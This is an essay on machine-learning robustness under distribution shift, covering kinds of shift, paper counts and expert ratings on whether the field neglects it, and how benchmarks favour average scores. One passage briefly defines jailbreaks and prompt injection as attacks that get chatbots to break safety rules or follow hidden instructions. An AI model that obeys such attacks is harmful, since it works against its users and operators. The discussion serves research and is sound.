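# Robustness under distribution shift: why machine learning research neglects it, and whether the problem is understood but hard

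## What distribution shift is, and the two claims made about it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A model trained to recognise animals in photographs may later have to recognise them in drawings, and one trained on patients at one hospital may be used at another in a different country. Accuracy usually falls when this happens, sometimes slightly and sometimes by tens of percentage points. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when inputs are rare, shifted or deliberately chosen to make the model fail.

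People who work on AI safety often make two claims about the problem. The first is that machine learning researchers neglect it, focusing on better average scores and paying little attention to failures on rare or unfamiliar inputs. Some add a second claim, that researchers understand the problem well enough but find it hard to solve. Neither claim implies the other, because researchers can understand a problem well or poorly regardless of how much they work on it.

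### Training and the i.i.d. test

Most of the systems at issue learn from examples. Each example pairs an input *x* (a photograph, a recording, a patient's test results) with a correct answer *y*, which practitioners call a label. The distribution is the pattern from which the examples come: how often each input turns up, and which answers go with it. The model *f* contains adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them, that determine its answer to any input. A loss function *ℓ* measures how wrong an answer is, and training adjusts the numbers so as to bring down the average loss over the *n* training examples:

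(1/*n*) × [ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *ℓ*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ) ]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, so the standard way of training is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The developer wants a low risk, meaning a low average loss over the whole population of cases. Nobody has the whole population, so developers use the sample instead. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes them as minimising the empirical risk "with the hope to approximate minimizing the risk".

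To check whether the hope was justified, developers hold some examples back from training and score the model on those. The held-back examples are drawn independently from the same pool as the training examples, so the literature calls them independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. An i.i.d. test catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples. With enough examples, it also gives a good estimate of how the model will do on more data of the same kind, but it gives no guarantee about data of a different kind. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) expresses shift as a difference between P(X, Y) in the source domain, where the model is trained, and P(X, Y) in the target domain, where it is used. ERM lowers an estimate of the source risk without reference to the target risk.

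Justin Gilmer gave a toy example in his early 2020 talk *The Robustness Problem*. A network learns to tell apples from oranges and scores 100% on an i.i.d. test, but it only checks whether the photograph has more red pixels than orange ones. If every apple in the dataset is red, the test apples are red too, so the test cannot reveal that the network would classify a green apple as an orange. A cue like this, which correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it, is called a spurious correlation. Gilmer titled his slide on i.i.d. test sets "The Biggest Lie in Machine Learning", and his next slide compared 99% accuracy in distribution with 63% outside it.

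### Kinds of shift

No method can prepare a model for a shift in which anything may change. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that labels photographs of cats and dogs. If the photographs stay the same but everyone starts calling cats dogs and dogs cats, a classifier that was always right becomes always wrong, and nothing in the new photographs reveals the switch. Researchers therefore sort shifts by what they assume stays fixed.

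Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer for any given input unchanged ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The model should still identify a pedestrian as a pedestrian, but the contrast and brightness of the picture are unlike anything in the training set.

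Label shift is a change in how often each answer is correct, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. The usual example is diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms, and the symptoms of flu do not depend on how many people have it. In an invented case, 80% of flu patients have both a fever and a cough, compared with 10% of other patients. In January, when 30% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with both symptoms has about a 77% chance of having it. In June, when only 3% have flu, the chance is about 20%. A model that learned in January to answer "flu" for patients with both symptoms will misdiagnose about four in five of them in June.

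Concept shift changes the relation between input and correct answer. Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks, so the same picture of one has different correct captions in different states. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the meanings of job titles also change over the years.

The proportions of different groups in the data can also change while the groups themselves stay the same. For example, a speech recogniser may be trained mostly on speakers with one accent and then used in a region where most people have another. Liu and colleagues call this group selection bias, and distinguish it from cases where the inputs differ but no particular subpopulation accounts for the difference.

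Real shifts seldom fit only one of these types. University lecture notes entitled *distribution shift* treat changes over time, between environments and between subgroups as mostly "an orthogonal property", separate from these types. For example, an older group of patients may have different symptoms, different rates of disease, or both. The terms are also not quite settled. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction for newcomers, defines label shift as a change in the answers while the inputs stay the same, which is closer to what most other authors mean by concept shift.

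All of these are natural shifts, which can arise without anyone trying to cause errors. An adversarial example is an input constructed to make the model fail. The best-known kind is a photograph altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which a classifier mislabels with high confidence. The distinction between natural shifts and adversarial examples is not always clear. Spammers, for example, cause a shift deliberately when they rewrite their messages to get past a filter. The textbook chapter also imagines a lender whose model has learned to associate Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, every applicant wears Oxfords without being any more creditworthy, so the lender's own decisions have caused the shift.

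Researchers disagree about how much the distinction between adversarial examples and distribution shift matters. Gilmer argued that it matters less than most people assumed. Any model with an error rate above zero makes errors somewhere, so some error must lie nearest to any given input, and he argued that an adversarial example is just that nearest error. In his view, adversarial examples were unsurprising, defending against them was a poor measure of robustness, and researchers should study distribution shift. Others treat the two problems separately because an adversary searches for failures that ordinary use might hardly ever produce.

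### A worked example

A model can have a high average score even if it fails on every example of a rare type. For example, a model that reads road scenes for a driver-assistance system might be right on 99% of ordinary scenes but always wrong when an ambulance is in front of a green light. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) uses this scene as one of its examples of unusual road events. If such scenes make up 0.1% of the test, the model's score is 0.999 × 99%, or about 98.9%.

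The developers have time for one improvement. Fixing the rare type completely would add 0.1 points to the test score, while raising accuracy on ordinary scenes from 99% to 99.2% would add 0.2, twice as much.

Now suppose that an error on the rare type does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, because the ordinary error is a needless warning chime and the rare one is a collision. Out of 100,000 scenes, 99,900 are ordinary and produce 999 errors, which do 999 units of harm. The other 100 scenes produce 100 errors, which do a million units of harm, about 99.9% of the total. Suppose also that the system moves to a district around a large hospital where the rare type makes up 20% of scenes. The model has not changed, but its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 99%, or 79.2%.

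| Model | Score on the test | Harm per 100,000 test scenes | Accuracy if the rare type is 20% of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.9% | 1,000,999 | 79.2% |
| Better on ordinary scenes | 99.1% | 1,000,799 | 79.4% |
| Rare type fixed | 99.0% | 999 | 99.2% |

The model with the best score does almost as much harm as the original and is barely more robust to the move. This result depends on how harmful each type of error is assumed to be. If a rare error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, rare errors account for about half the total harm. If the two are equally harmful, rare errors account for only 9%, and the developers would be right to work on ordinary scenes first, as long as the mix of scenes doesn't change. An average that counts every example equally is a sensible guide when errors are roughly equally harmful and the proportions in the test match those in use, but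 the score doesn't show whether either condition holds.

### The claim of neglect, 2016 to 2021

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early and much-cited statement of distribution shift as a safety problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed robustness to it as one of five research problems to do with accidents. Their running example was a cleaning robot. Harsh materials that work well on a factory floor could do a lot of damage in an office, and if the robot has never encountered pets, it may try to wash the office's pets with soap. They were as worried about misplaced confidence as about errors. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. They set two goals for a model on a new distribution: it should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously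 or ask a person. They described ordinary machine learning as resting on an "extremely brittle implicit contract", under which a system need only work if training and test distributions are identical, a condition they considered hard to check and rare in practice.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that distribution shift already had a sizable body of prior work, unlike the problem of systems that pursue a badly chosen objective. They pointed to more specific gaps. Machine learning had barely taken up the tools econometricians had developed for models that specify only part of a distribution, and hardly anyone had studied what an agent should do once it detects that it is in an unfamiliar situation.

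Three years later, Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, made a broader charge. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he observed that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and OpenAI Five were superhuman in narrow domains but could fail in surprising ways. He thought the research community was not paying much attention to this and had "almost gotten obsessed with producing flashy results" at the expense of rigorous science and engineering. He said some other engineering disciplines concentrate much more on reliability, and he trusted them more to get it right by default. He expected AI researchers to follow only under strong commercial or outside pressure.

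Gleave hedged this claim considerably. He granted that autonomous vehicles had a reasonable safety record because their risks were obvious, and he expected a huge effort wherever problems became obvious. He also thought that most work relevant to AI safety came from people who had never heard the term. This makes his charge harder to test, since such work may go under other names. He was giving one insider's impression, which he called a sociological argument. Within months, Gilmer estimated that there were more than 2,000 papers on adversarial examples, which fits poorly with Gleave's impression of that part of robustness.

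Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, turned the complaint into a research agenda, with robustness as the first of four areas. They divided robustness into resistance to adversaries and resistance to "Black Swans", their term for rare and extreme events outside a system's experience. One of their examples is the stop sign. It may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and sometimes a driver should disregard it, as when it is printed on a shirt or a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Models trained on petabytes of driving data still could not handle the many rare cases like these. Part of their explanation was that the field had concentrated for many years on getting systems to work at all. Now that systems did work, they argued, the field's goals should extend beyond accuracy, speed and scale. They compared the situation with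 civil engineering, where nobody asks for a "safe bridge" because every bridge is expected to be safe.

The appendix of the same paper is more measured than its conclusion. There Hendrycks and colleagues graded each problem for neglectedness, based on how much research was under way, and separately for tractability, based on how much progress one could expect. Adversarial robustness received the lowest grade for neglectedness, the grade for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Rare events received the middle grade, below the one for problems on which few papers appear. Hendrycks and colleagues noted, however, that unforeseen kinds of attack remained fairly neglected within adversarial robustness. In a 2022 follow-up, Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks again rated adversarial robustness as little neglected and described progress on it as slow.

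### Three senses of neglect and four tests of understanding

These statements do not all mean the same thing by neglect, and "well understood" is at least as elastic.

| Claim | Sense | Evidence that would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected | Few papers | A low count of work on robustness |
| Neglected | Small share of the field | A low count relative to everything else the field publishes |
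| Neglected | Too little progress | Failures that persist, set against the harm they do |
| Well understood | Formally stated | A definition precise enough to prove things about |
| Well understood | Causes known | An explanation of why models fail that survives experiment |
| Well understood | Failures predictable | Correct forecasts, before deployment, of where and how badly a model will fail |
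| Well understood | Remedy known | Knowledge of what would work, even if it is too costly to use |

A topic can be neglected in one sense but not another. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while its robustness papers grow from 100 to 500, robustness has five times as many papers a year but half the share. The third sense concerns progress. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit co-founded by Gleave, judged that adversarial robustness had received significant attention "but with only modest progress". On that assessment, the topic is neglected only in the sense of progress, if at all, and more papers of the same kind would not obviously help.

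Distribution shift does best on the first test of understanding. Its basic definition fits on one line and also applies to today's large general-purpose models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same three categories of covariate, label and concept shift for these models, and reports that they still sometimes make unacceptable errors under shift. But the formal theory is still being developed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticizes earlier theory for assuming that each input has exactly one correct label, when real labels are often noisy.

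Two cases from *Environment and Distribution Shift* show that the other tests can give different results. In the first, a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. The firm consulted some of the chapter's authors, who warned that a classifier would separate the two sets of samples almost perfectly, but by age, hormones, diet and many other factors unrelated to the disease, so it would be of little use on real patients. This problem could fairly be called understood but hard. They knew the cause and predicted the failure, but they doubted that conventional methods could correct it, and the obvious remedy, blood from healthy older men, was difficult to get.

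In the other case, a company trained a roadside detector partly on images from a video game engine. It did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned the texture. This explanation is just as clear as in the first case, but it was found only after the failure, so it does not pass the test of prediction. Amodei and colleagues had a general reason to expect more cases like this. Many methods for coping with shift assume that the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. Nobody can check that assumption without labelled data from the new setting, which developers usually lack, so a method may fail unnoticed when the assumption is false.

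The two claims also affect each other. Later in his interview with AI Impacts, Gleave said that models had beaten people on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, but not on pictures taken casually with a phone. He said the research community sometimes seemed uninterested in such problems, partly because "no one has a solid angle of attack". If he was right, researchers neglect these problems partly because they don't know how to solve them, and it is defensible for them to work where they expect to make more progress. If a remedy is known but expensive, as with the blood samples, the explanation has to lie with the people who would pay for it.

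## How much robustness research there is

Gleave's claim of neglect was an impression, and Hendrycks and colleagues supported theirs with grades. Other researchers have counted papers and found well over ten thousand on adversarial examples, though these probably make up a small share of the field. The counts show much less about the amount of work on natural shift, because none of them counts it separately.

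### What influential papers praise

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), studied which values machine learning papers promote, where a value is a property that people consider desirable in research, such as accuracy, speed or novelty. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and noted every value that each sentence promoted. They started with a short list of ethical principles from earlier literature and added other values as they found them. In total, they annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

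Performance was the most common label, appearing in 96 of the 100 papers. Generalization came second, with 89 papers, just ahead of building on past work, with 88. Efficiency and quantitative evidence each appeared in about 85 papers, and novelty in 77. Robustness had its own label but was not among these six, so it appeared in at most 77 papers, and possibly far fewer.

The annotated sentences give a better idea of what the papers meant by robustness. An appendix to *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* prints 100 of them, picked at random, and at least ten carry the robustness label. Most of those ten are about adversarial examples. One is about wrong labels in the training data, and another uses "robust" only to say that a result held for different network designs. None mentions a natural shift such as a new hospital or country. We can't use these sentences to estimate what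 share of papers dealt with robustness, since a single paper on adversarial defences can supply many sentences.

The 89% figure for generalization mostly counts papers whose authors meant something weaker than robustness to distribution shift. Birhane and colleagues merged three labels under that heading: generalization itself, a small gap between training and test results, and flexibility, meaning that a method extends to other tasks. Authors typically said that a model generalized because it scored well on several datasets or tasks. In one of the randomly chosen examples, the authors report beating their rivals on "multiple datasets". In another, the authors compare two models on held-out documents, which is in effect an i.i.d. test. Authors seldom explained why they had chosen their datasets, or gave reasons to expect similar results on others.

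Birhane and colleagues also criticised the assumption behind such claims, that new data will resemble old data. They pointed out that models in use help change the world they make predictions about, as the lender did with its applicants' shoes, and that none of the 100 papers acknowledged this.

Their finding about performance is more directly relevant to the claim of neglect. The papers "consistently and without discussion" measured performance as correctness averaged over individual predictions, with every example counting equally. The same kind of average hid the ambulance scenes in the worked example. Its usefulness depends on how harmful the different errors are, but 98 of the 100 papers did not mention any possible negative effects of the work.

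The study supports the claim that average scores dominated how the field judged its work. It is weaker evidence about which problems influential authors worked on, and it can't show what share of the work went to robustness, because a paper can promote performance and still be about robustness. For example, one of the ten sentences that Birhane and colleagues chose at random to illustrate performance comes from a paper on adversarial robustness, which reports "high robust accuracy".

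The labelling also involved judgement. Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time, but a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was 0.45 for the values in each paper, which counts as moderate. Agreement on the ranking of the values was stronger. Birhane and colleagues chose the papers for their influence and did not claim they were typical. The most recent papers are from 2019.

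Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and built word lists to detect ten values automatically. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalizability and novelty. Robustness was not one of the ten values. *Research Borderlands* (2025), which borrows the same scheme, lists "robustness" as another name for a value also called generalization, adaptability and flexibility. A count on this basis would treat a paper that tests a model at a new hospital the same way as one that applies an old method to a second dataset, so this much larger sample does not establish how much attention robustness gets.

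### Counts of papers on adversarial examples

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) counts papers by topic, using a map of the scientific literature made by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The map sorts papers into clusters based on the citations between them, so it can group papers on the same subject even when they use different words.

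They looked for research on robustness, on interpretability (understanding the inner workings of models) and on reward learning (having a model learn what its objective should be). First they drew up keywords for each area from three summaries of AI safety research. They picked out the 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of the keywords. Next they read titles and threw out clusters on unrelated subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. Finally they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of these and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the sample looked relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. Three of the eight, with a total of 6,154 papers, were about robustness.

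| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Making adversarial examples and defending against them | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, and some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verifying machine learning systems, and some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |

If these estimates are right, about 5,600 of the papers were relevant, though each percentage could be off by ten points. Robustness was the largest of the three areas, ahead of interpretability, which had 5,004 papers. The clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014, and growth accelerated around 2017. Research on adversarial examples was therefore expanding quickly by the time Gleave made his complaint in 2019.

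Adversarial examples dominate the table partly because of how Toner and Acharya searched. Their definition of robustness research included work on models that happen to meet unfamiliar conditions. But they left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because researchers use the term across many areas of machine learning, and searching for it would have returned too many papers. A cluster of papers on adapting medical models to new scanners, for example, could get onto their list only if at least 5% of those papers contained one of the other keywords. Toner and Acharya expected that many relevant papers lay outside the clusters they identified.

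Their reason for leaving the term out is mild evidence against neglect, since the phrase would have been convenient to search for if few researchers used it. The evidence is mild because a paper can mention distribution shift without trying to address it.

A second count covers only adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, kept a running list of preprints on the subject, which had 13,697 entries by mid-September 2025. Gilmer's estimate in early 2020 was more than 2,000, so the literature seems to have grown more than fivefold in under six years, although they may not have counted the same things.

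Other researchers have since continued the list automatically. They trained a simple text classifier on Carlini's entries that scores each new preprint by the words it contains, and they list every paper that scores 40% or more. By 1 September 2026 they had added 2,806 papers, about eight a day.

Adding the two numbers together would not give a reliable count. The classifier almost always ranked papers from Carlini's list above others in a test on held-out papers, but those came from the same distribution as its training data, and the subject has changed since. Many of the papers from August 2026 are about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules, or about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. These fit a broad definition of adversarial examples, but some of the other papers don't, such as one on firewalls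 that protect databases and one on detecting attacks on power systems.

The count also depends heavily on the threshold. Only 40 of the 226 papers from August scored 90% or more. If August was typical, a 90% threshold would leave about 500 papers a year and exclude many that are clearly about attacks on models. Even 500 a year is far too many to say that papers on adversarial examples are rare.

### Share of papers at the leading conferences

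In 2026 a group interested in AI safety tried to measure what share of machine learning research each topic accounts for. They had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading conferences in the field. There were 55,794 papers, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

The model put each paper into one of four classes:

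- AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced models and from models that pursue the wrong goals
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then assigned each AI safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. It found 2,328 safety papers, 4.2% of all accepted papers, and put 298 of them (0.5% of all accepted papers) under adversarial robustness. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

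The categories almost certainly miss much of the relevant work, so the 0.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that robustness gets only a small share of the field's attention. None of the 17 subdomains is for distribution shift. A paper on a diagnostic model that fails at a new hospital would most naturally go under reliability, or under general capabilities if its authors present it as a way to raise accuracy. A paper on altered photographs that fool an image classifier might also be put in one of those two categories, because it need not involve advanced models or wrong goals.

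The yearly totals suggest that this happened often. The model classified only nine of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety papers of any kind, and 114 of 16,042 (0.7%) from 2019 to 2022. Yet Toner and Acharya had found thousands of papers on adversarial examples by 2021, and in the same year Hendrycks and colleagues rated adversarial robustness as one of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. A topic that popular is unlikely to have produced fewer than 114 papers at the three main conferences in four years, so the model probably put most of them in other classes.

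Some robustness work is classified under other safety categories. Another 286 papers are under red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately attack a model to find its failures. Including them brings the share to about 1%.

The 0.5% is therefore best read as a minimum. If the model missed four out of every five papers on adversarial robustness, the true share would be about 2.7%, which is still small. A share that small need not conflict with the grade from Hendrycks and colleagues, because in a field with hundreds of topics, a topic with 2% or 3% of the papers could well be among the ten largest. Whether it amounts to neglect depends on how much work the problem needs, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

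The rise in safety's share doesn't show that robustness research grew either. Interpretability is the largest safety subdomain, with 657 papers, and it overtook adversarial robustness in 2023. Some of the rise also came from subjects that had hardly existed at these conferences before, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. The rise does mean that complaints from 2019 to 2021 about the field's general lack of interest in safety are out of date.

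Natural shift is not counted separately in any of these figures. The studies of values may include it under generalization, Toner and Acharya chose not to search for the term, and Carlini's list does not cover it. It is missing because of how people counted, so its absence is not evidence that researchers ignore it.

### Expert ratings of neglect

In their 2022 follow-up, Hendrycks and Woodside gave each research problem, including some that the counts leave out, one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They gave adversarial robustness three dots for importance, two for tractability and only one for neglectedness, because so many people were working on it.

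Hendrycks and Woodside did not rate performing well under natural shift. The nearest topic on their list is anomaly detection, also known as out-of-distribution detection, in which a model has to notice that an input is unlike its training data. This is the second of the two goals that Amodei and colleagues had set. Hendrycks and Woodside gave it two dots for neglectedness. Many researchers worked on it after years of effort to build a community, but its most cited paper had a little over 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. They thought progress was even slower than on adversarial robustness, and suggested this might be because the field was smaller.

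Comparing two papers' citations is a crude way to measure two fields, but both that comparison and the random sentences from Birhane and colleagues suggest that, within robustness, adversarial examples attracted much more attention than accidental encounters with unfamiliar data. Problems that received three dots for neglectedness got even less attention. Hendrycks and Woodside reported that nobody was working on one of them, building AI systems that can do research in moral philosophy.

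In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch scored how neglected ten research areas were in 2015 and 2020, and forecast their scores for 2030. A score of 10 would mean extreme neglect. One of the areas, out-of-distribution robustness, includes natural shift, because it covers systems whose surroundings change between training, testing and use. Five of the ten areas are shown here.

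| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Learning people's preferences | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Fairness | 7/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

For 2020, only preference learning scored lower than out-of-distribution robustness. Critch thought robustness to changing environments had never been especially neglected in the history of automation, and he expected commercial incentives to keep it that way.

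These scores measure something different from the dots. Critch defined neglect as the amount of technical progress in an area relative to the amount he thought it needed, and said he was not measuring "buzz". His low score therefore contradicts the claim that natural shift has seen too little progress, which paper counts can't test. But the score is weak evidence. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and wrote that he had reached his views with almost no deference to other researchers. He also gave no measurements of how models perform under shift.

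The scores also depend on how much progress Critch considered necessary. He was concerned with existential safety, by which he meant preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction, and he rated out-of-distribution robustness only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to that goal. He thought progress on it would mostly help companies deploy more AI sooner. Someone who cares mainly about misdiagnosed patients could accept all his facts about progress and still give it a higher neglect score.

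Hendrycks and Woodside, by contrast, held that a safe superintelligence would have to be highly reliable, and observed that no perception task requiring machine learning had yet reached a human level of robustness. They could still give robustness a low rating for neglectedness because the rating reflects how many people were working on adversarial robustness. Under Critch's definition, they would presumably have rated it high, since progress was slow on a problem of the highest importance. Both sources describe robustness as not very neglected, but only Critch was saying that progress was nearly adequate, and he was talking about a different kind of robustness.

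Both sources also found gaps within topics they did not consider neglected overall. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that academics rarely studied adversarial robustness in large systems because they lacked the computing power. Few researchers considered attackers with large budgets, and work on detecting anomalies in text lagged behind work on images. Critch thought robustness had been somewhat neglected in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, though less so by 2020 than in 2015. He also found very little research on whether the organisations that use AI can cope when it fails. The one example he recommended, a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, had eight citations.

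## How benchmarks direct research towards average performance

Benchmarks explain much of the reliance on average scores that Birhane and colleagues found in influential papers. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score for comparing models built by different people. Benchmarks can steer work away from robustness even if nobody is hostile to it, because rare inputs count for a little less at each step between collecting the data and starting the next project.

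### How rare inputs drop out

People who build datasets usually gather what is easy to find, such as photographs on the web. They often discard items whose labels people can't agree on, which tend to be the unusual ones. Then they split the collection at random into training and test sets, so both have the same gaps. If nobody photographed an ambulance in front of a green light, a model loses no points for misreading that scene. Rare inputs that were collected can still be missing from the test set. If a type of input makes up one in 10,000 items in the collection, a test set of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none.

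Benchmark organisers rank the entries by average score. Getting every rare scene right added only 0.1 points to the driver-assistance model's score. On a test of 10,000 images, chance typically moves a score of 90% by about 0.3 points, so readers could not tell a 0.1-point improvement from luck.

The ranking also affects what gets published. Reviewers want evidence that a new method improves on older ones, and a higher score on a familiar benchmark is the quickest to give. A method that gets every rare image right but loses half a point on the ordinary ones will rank below the method it was meant to replace. Its developers can still publish, but they first have to persuade reviewers that a different measure matters.

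Other researchers then download the winner's code and try to improve on it. Over some years, they choose the network design, the training schedule and dozens of smaller settings because each one raises the average score. Anyone with a new idea for handling rare inputs has to compare an untuned method with one that hundreds of people have tuned. By then, few people still ask how the dataset was made. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), a research agenda on the history of these datasets, describes them as having passed into "the black box of regular machine learning practice".

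Although benchmarks don't reward robustness directly, a change that helps on ordinary inputs may also help on unfamiliar ones, so robustness may still improve.

### From DARPA's shared tests to ImageNet

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Bernard Koch and David Peterson use interviews and computational analyses to trace how benchmarking came to dominate AI research. In their account, researchers and funders treated AI as a basic science until the late 1980s. Researchers explored freely, and their results were judged by peer review and theoretical agreement. The results disappointed funders, who cut their support during the 1980s, and the US government then redirected the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest.

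Speech recognition was one of the first areas to adopt shared benchmarks. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, complained that most people in the field behaved like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers. When DARPA, the US military's research agency, returned to funding speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it made teams work on shared recordings. A government standards laboratory scored every system on recordings the teams had not seen, so officials could tell which approach worked best without understanding it or trusting its inventors.

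TIMIT, a dataset from this period, contains recordings of 630 Americans from eight dialect regions, each reading ten sentences. Of these speakers, 438 are men, so an average over all speakers gives men about 70% of the weight. A system could do badly on one small dialect group with very little effect on its average score.

ImageNet brought the same arrangement to computer vision on a larger scale. Its yearly contest, held from 2010 to 2017, gave entrants about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the model's five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. Researchers had argued about neural networks for decades, and many doubted them. Because everyone accepted the test, the 11-point gap settled the argument,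 and within a few years nearly all the leading entrants used neural networks.

Koch and Peterson think this efficiency had drawbacks. Benchmarks gave researchers a clear task, helped the field absorb newcomers quickly and provided unmistakable signs of progress. They also made research conservative, because an unfamiliar approach usually scores worse at first. Koch and Peterson blame the resulting "monoculture" of ever-larger models for slow progress on explainability, ethical harms and energy use, none of which predictive accuracy measures. Robustness to shift fits the same pattern, since an i.i.d. test doesn't measure it either. But a history of one field can't establish what researchers would have worked on without benchmarks, and Koch and Peterson themselves describe the period before benchmarks as a failure.

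### How few datasets carry the work

The gaps in a dataset matter more when everybody uses it. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how concentrated dataset use was between 2015 and 2020, using data from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which papers used which datasets for which tasks. For each task, such as recognising faces or answering questions, the paper calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all of them use the same one.

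Dataset use within tasks became more concentrated over the period. In the typical task community, about 58% of uses were of datasets that others had built for a different task. The figure was about 72% in computer vision but only 27% in language processing, where researchers built more of their own datasets. Across the field, datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

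Borrowing a dataset from another task adds another mismatch, because its creators chose cases for a different purpose, and those may not be the cases that matter for the new task. The study measured the use of datasets and did not test whether concentration made models less robust. Its figures also stop in 2020, before large language models changed which tests researchers care about.

### The winner's curse

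In *Winner's Curse?*, D. Sculley and colleagues (2018) argued that competition for higher scores had weakened the evidence behind those scores. Their short position paper reports no new experiments and relies on cases where other researchers retested published improvements. Gábor Melis and colleagues tuned the settings of several language models equally thoroughly and found that a standard design from the 1990s beat more recent ones. Mario Lucic and colleagues compared competing versions of a popular method for generating images and found that, with enough tuning, none was consistently better than an early version from 2014.

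Leaderboards can produce a winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth. Suppose 20 teams have equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and test them on 10,000 images. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 90.6%. The winning team will report an improvement of more than half a point, although its model is no better than the others. In practice, models tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller, but many published improvements are also small.

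Sculley and colleagues blamed incentives more than carelessness, because beating earlier methods gets a paper accepted and careful checking takes time. They wanted researchers to break results down by category, since a model can get worse on one kind of input while its overall score rises. They also recommended testing on data unlike the test set, such as images with different backgrounds or users from different populations. Both checks would reveal some of the failures that an average hides, but they don't help a new method beat earlier ones.

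### What benchmarks get right

Benchmarks also make claims of progress easier to compare. Before shared tests, researchers could choose the data, metric and baselines for their own claims. With a shared test, an unknown student can quickly show that a new method beats one from a famous laboratory, and others can check the result and build on it. Robustness researchers also need shared tests to find out whether a proposed fix works.

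Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks more specifically in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He argues that model rankings often carry over to new data, though he concedes that absolute scores often don't. For instance, when researchers collected a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure, accuracy fell but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

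Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) put this to a harder test in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, with other categories and much noisier labels, and trained the best-known network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is good evidence that researchers competing on ImageNet for years had found designs that were better in general, and had not only learned to exploit its quirks.

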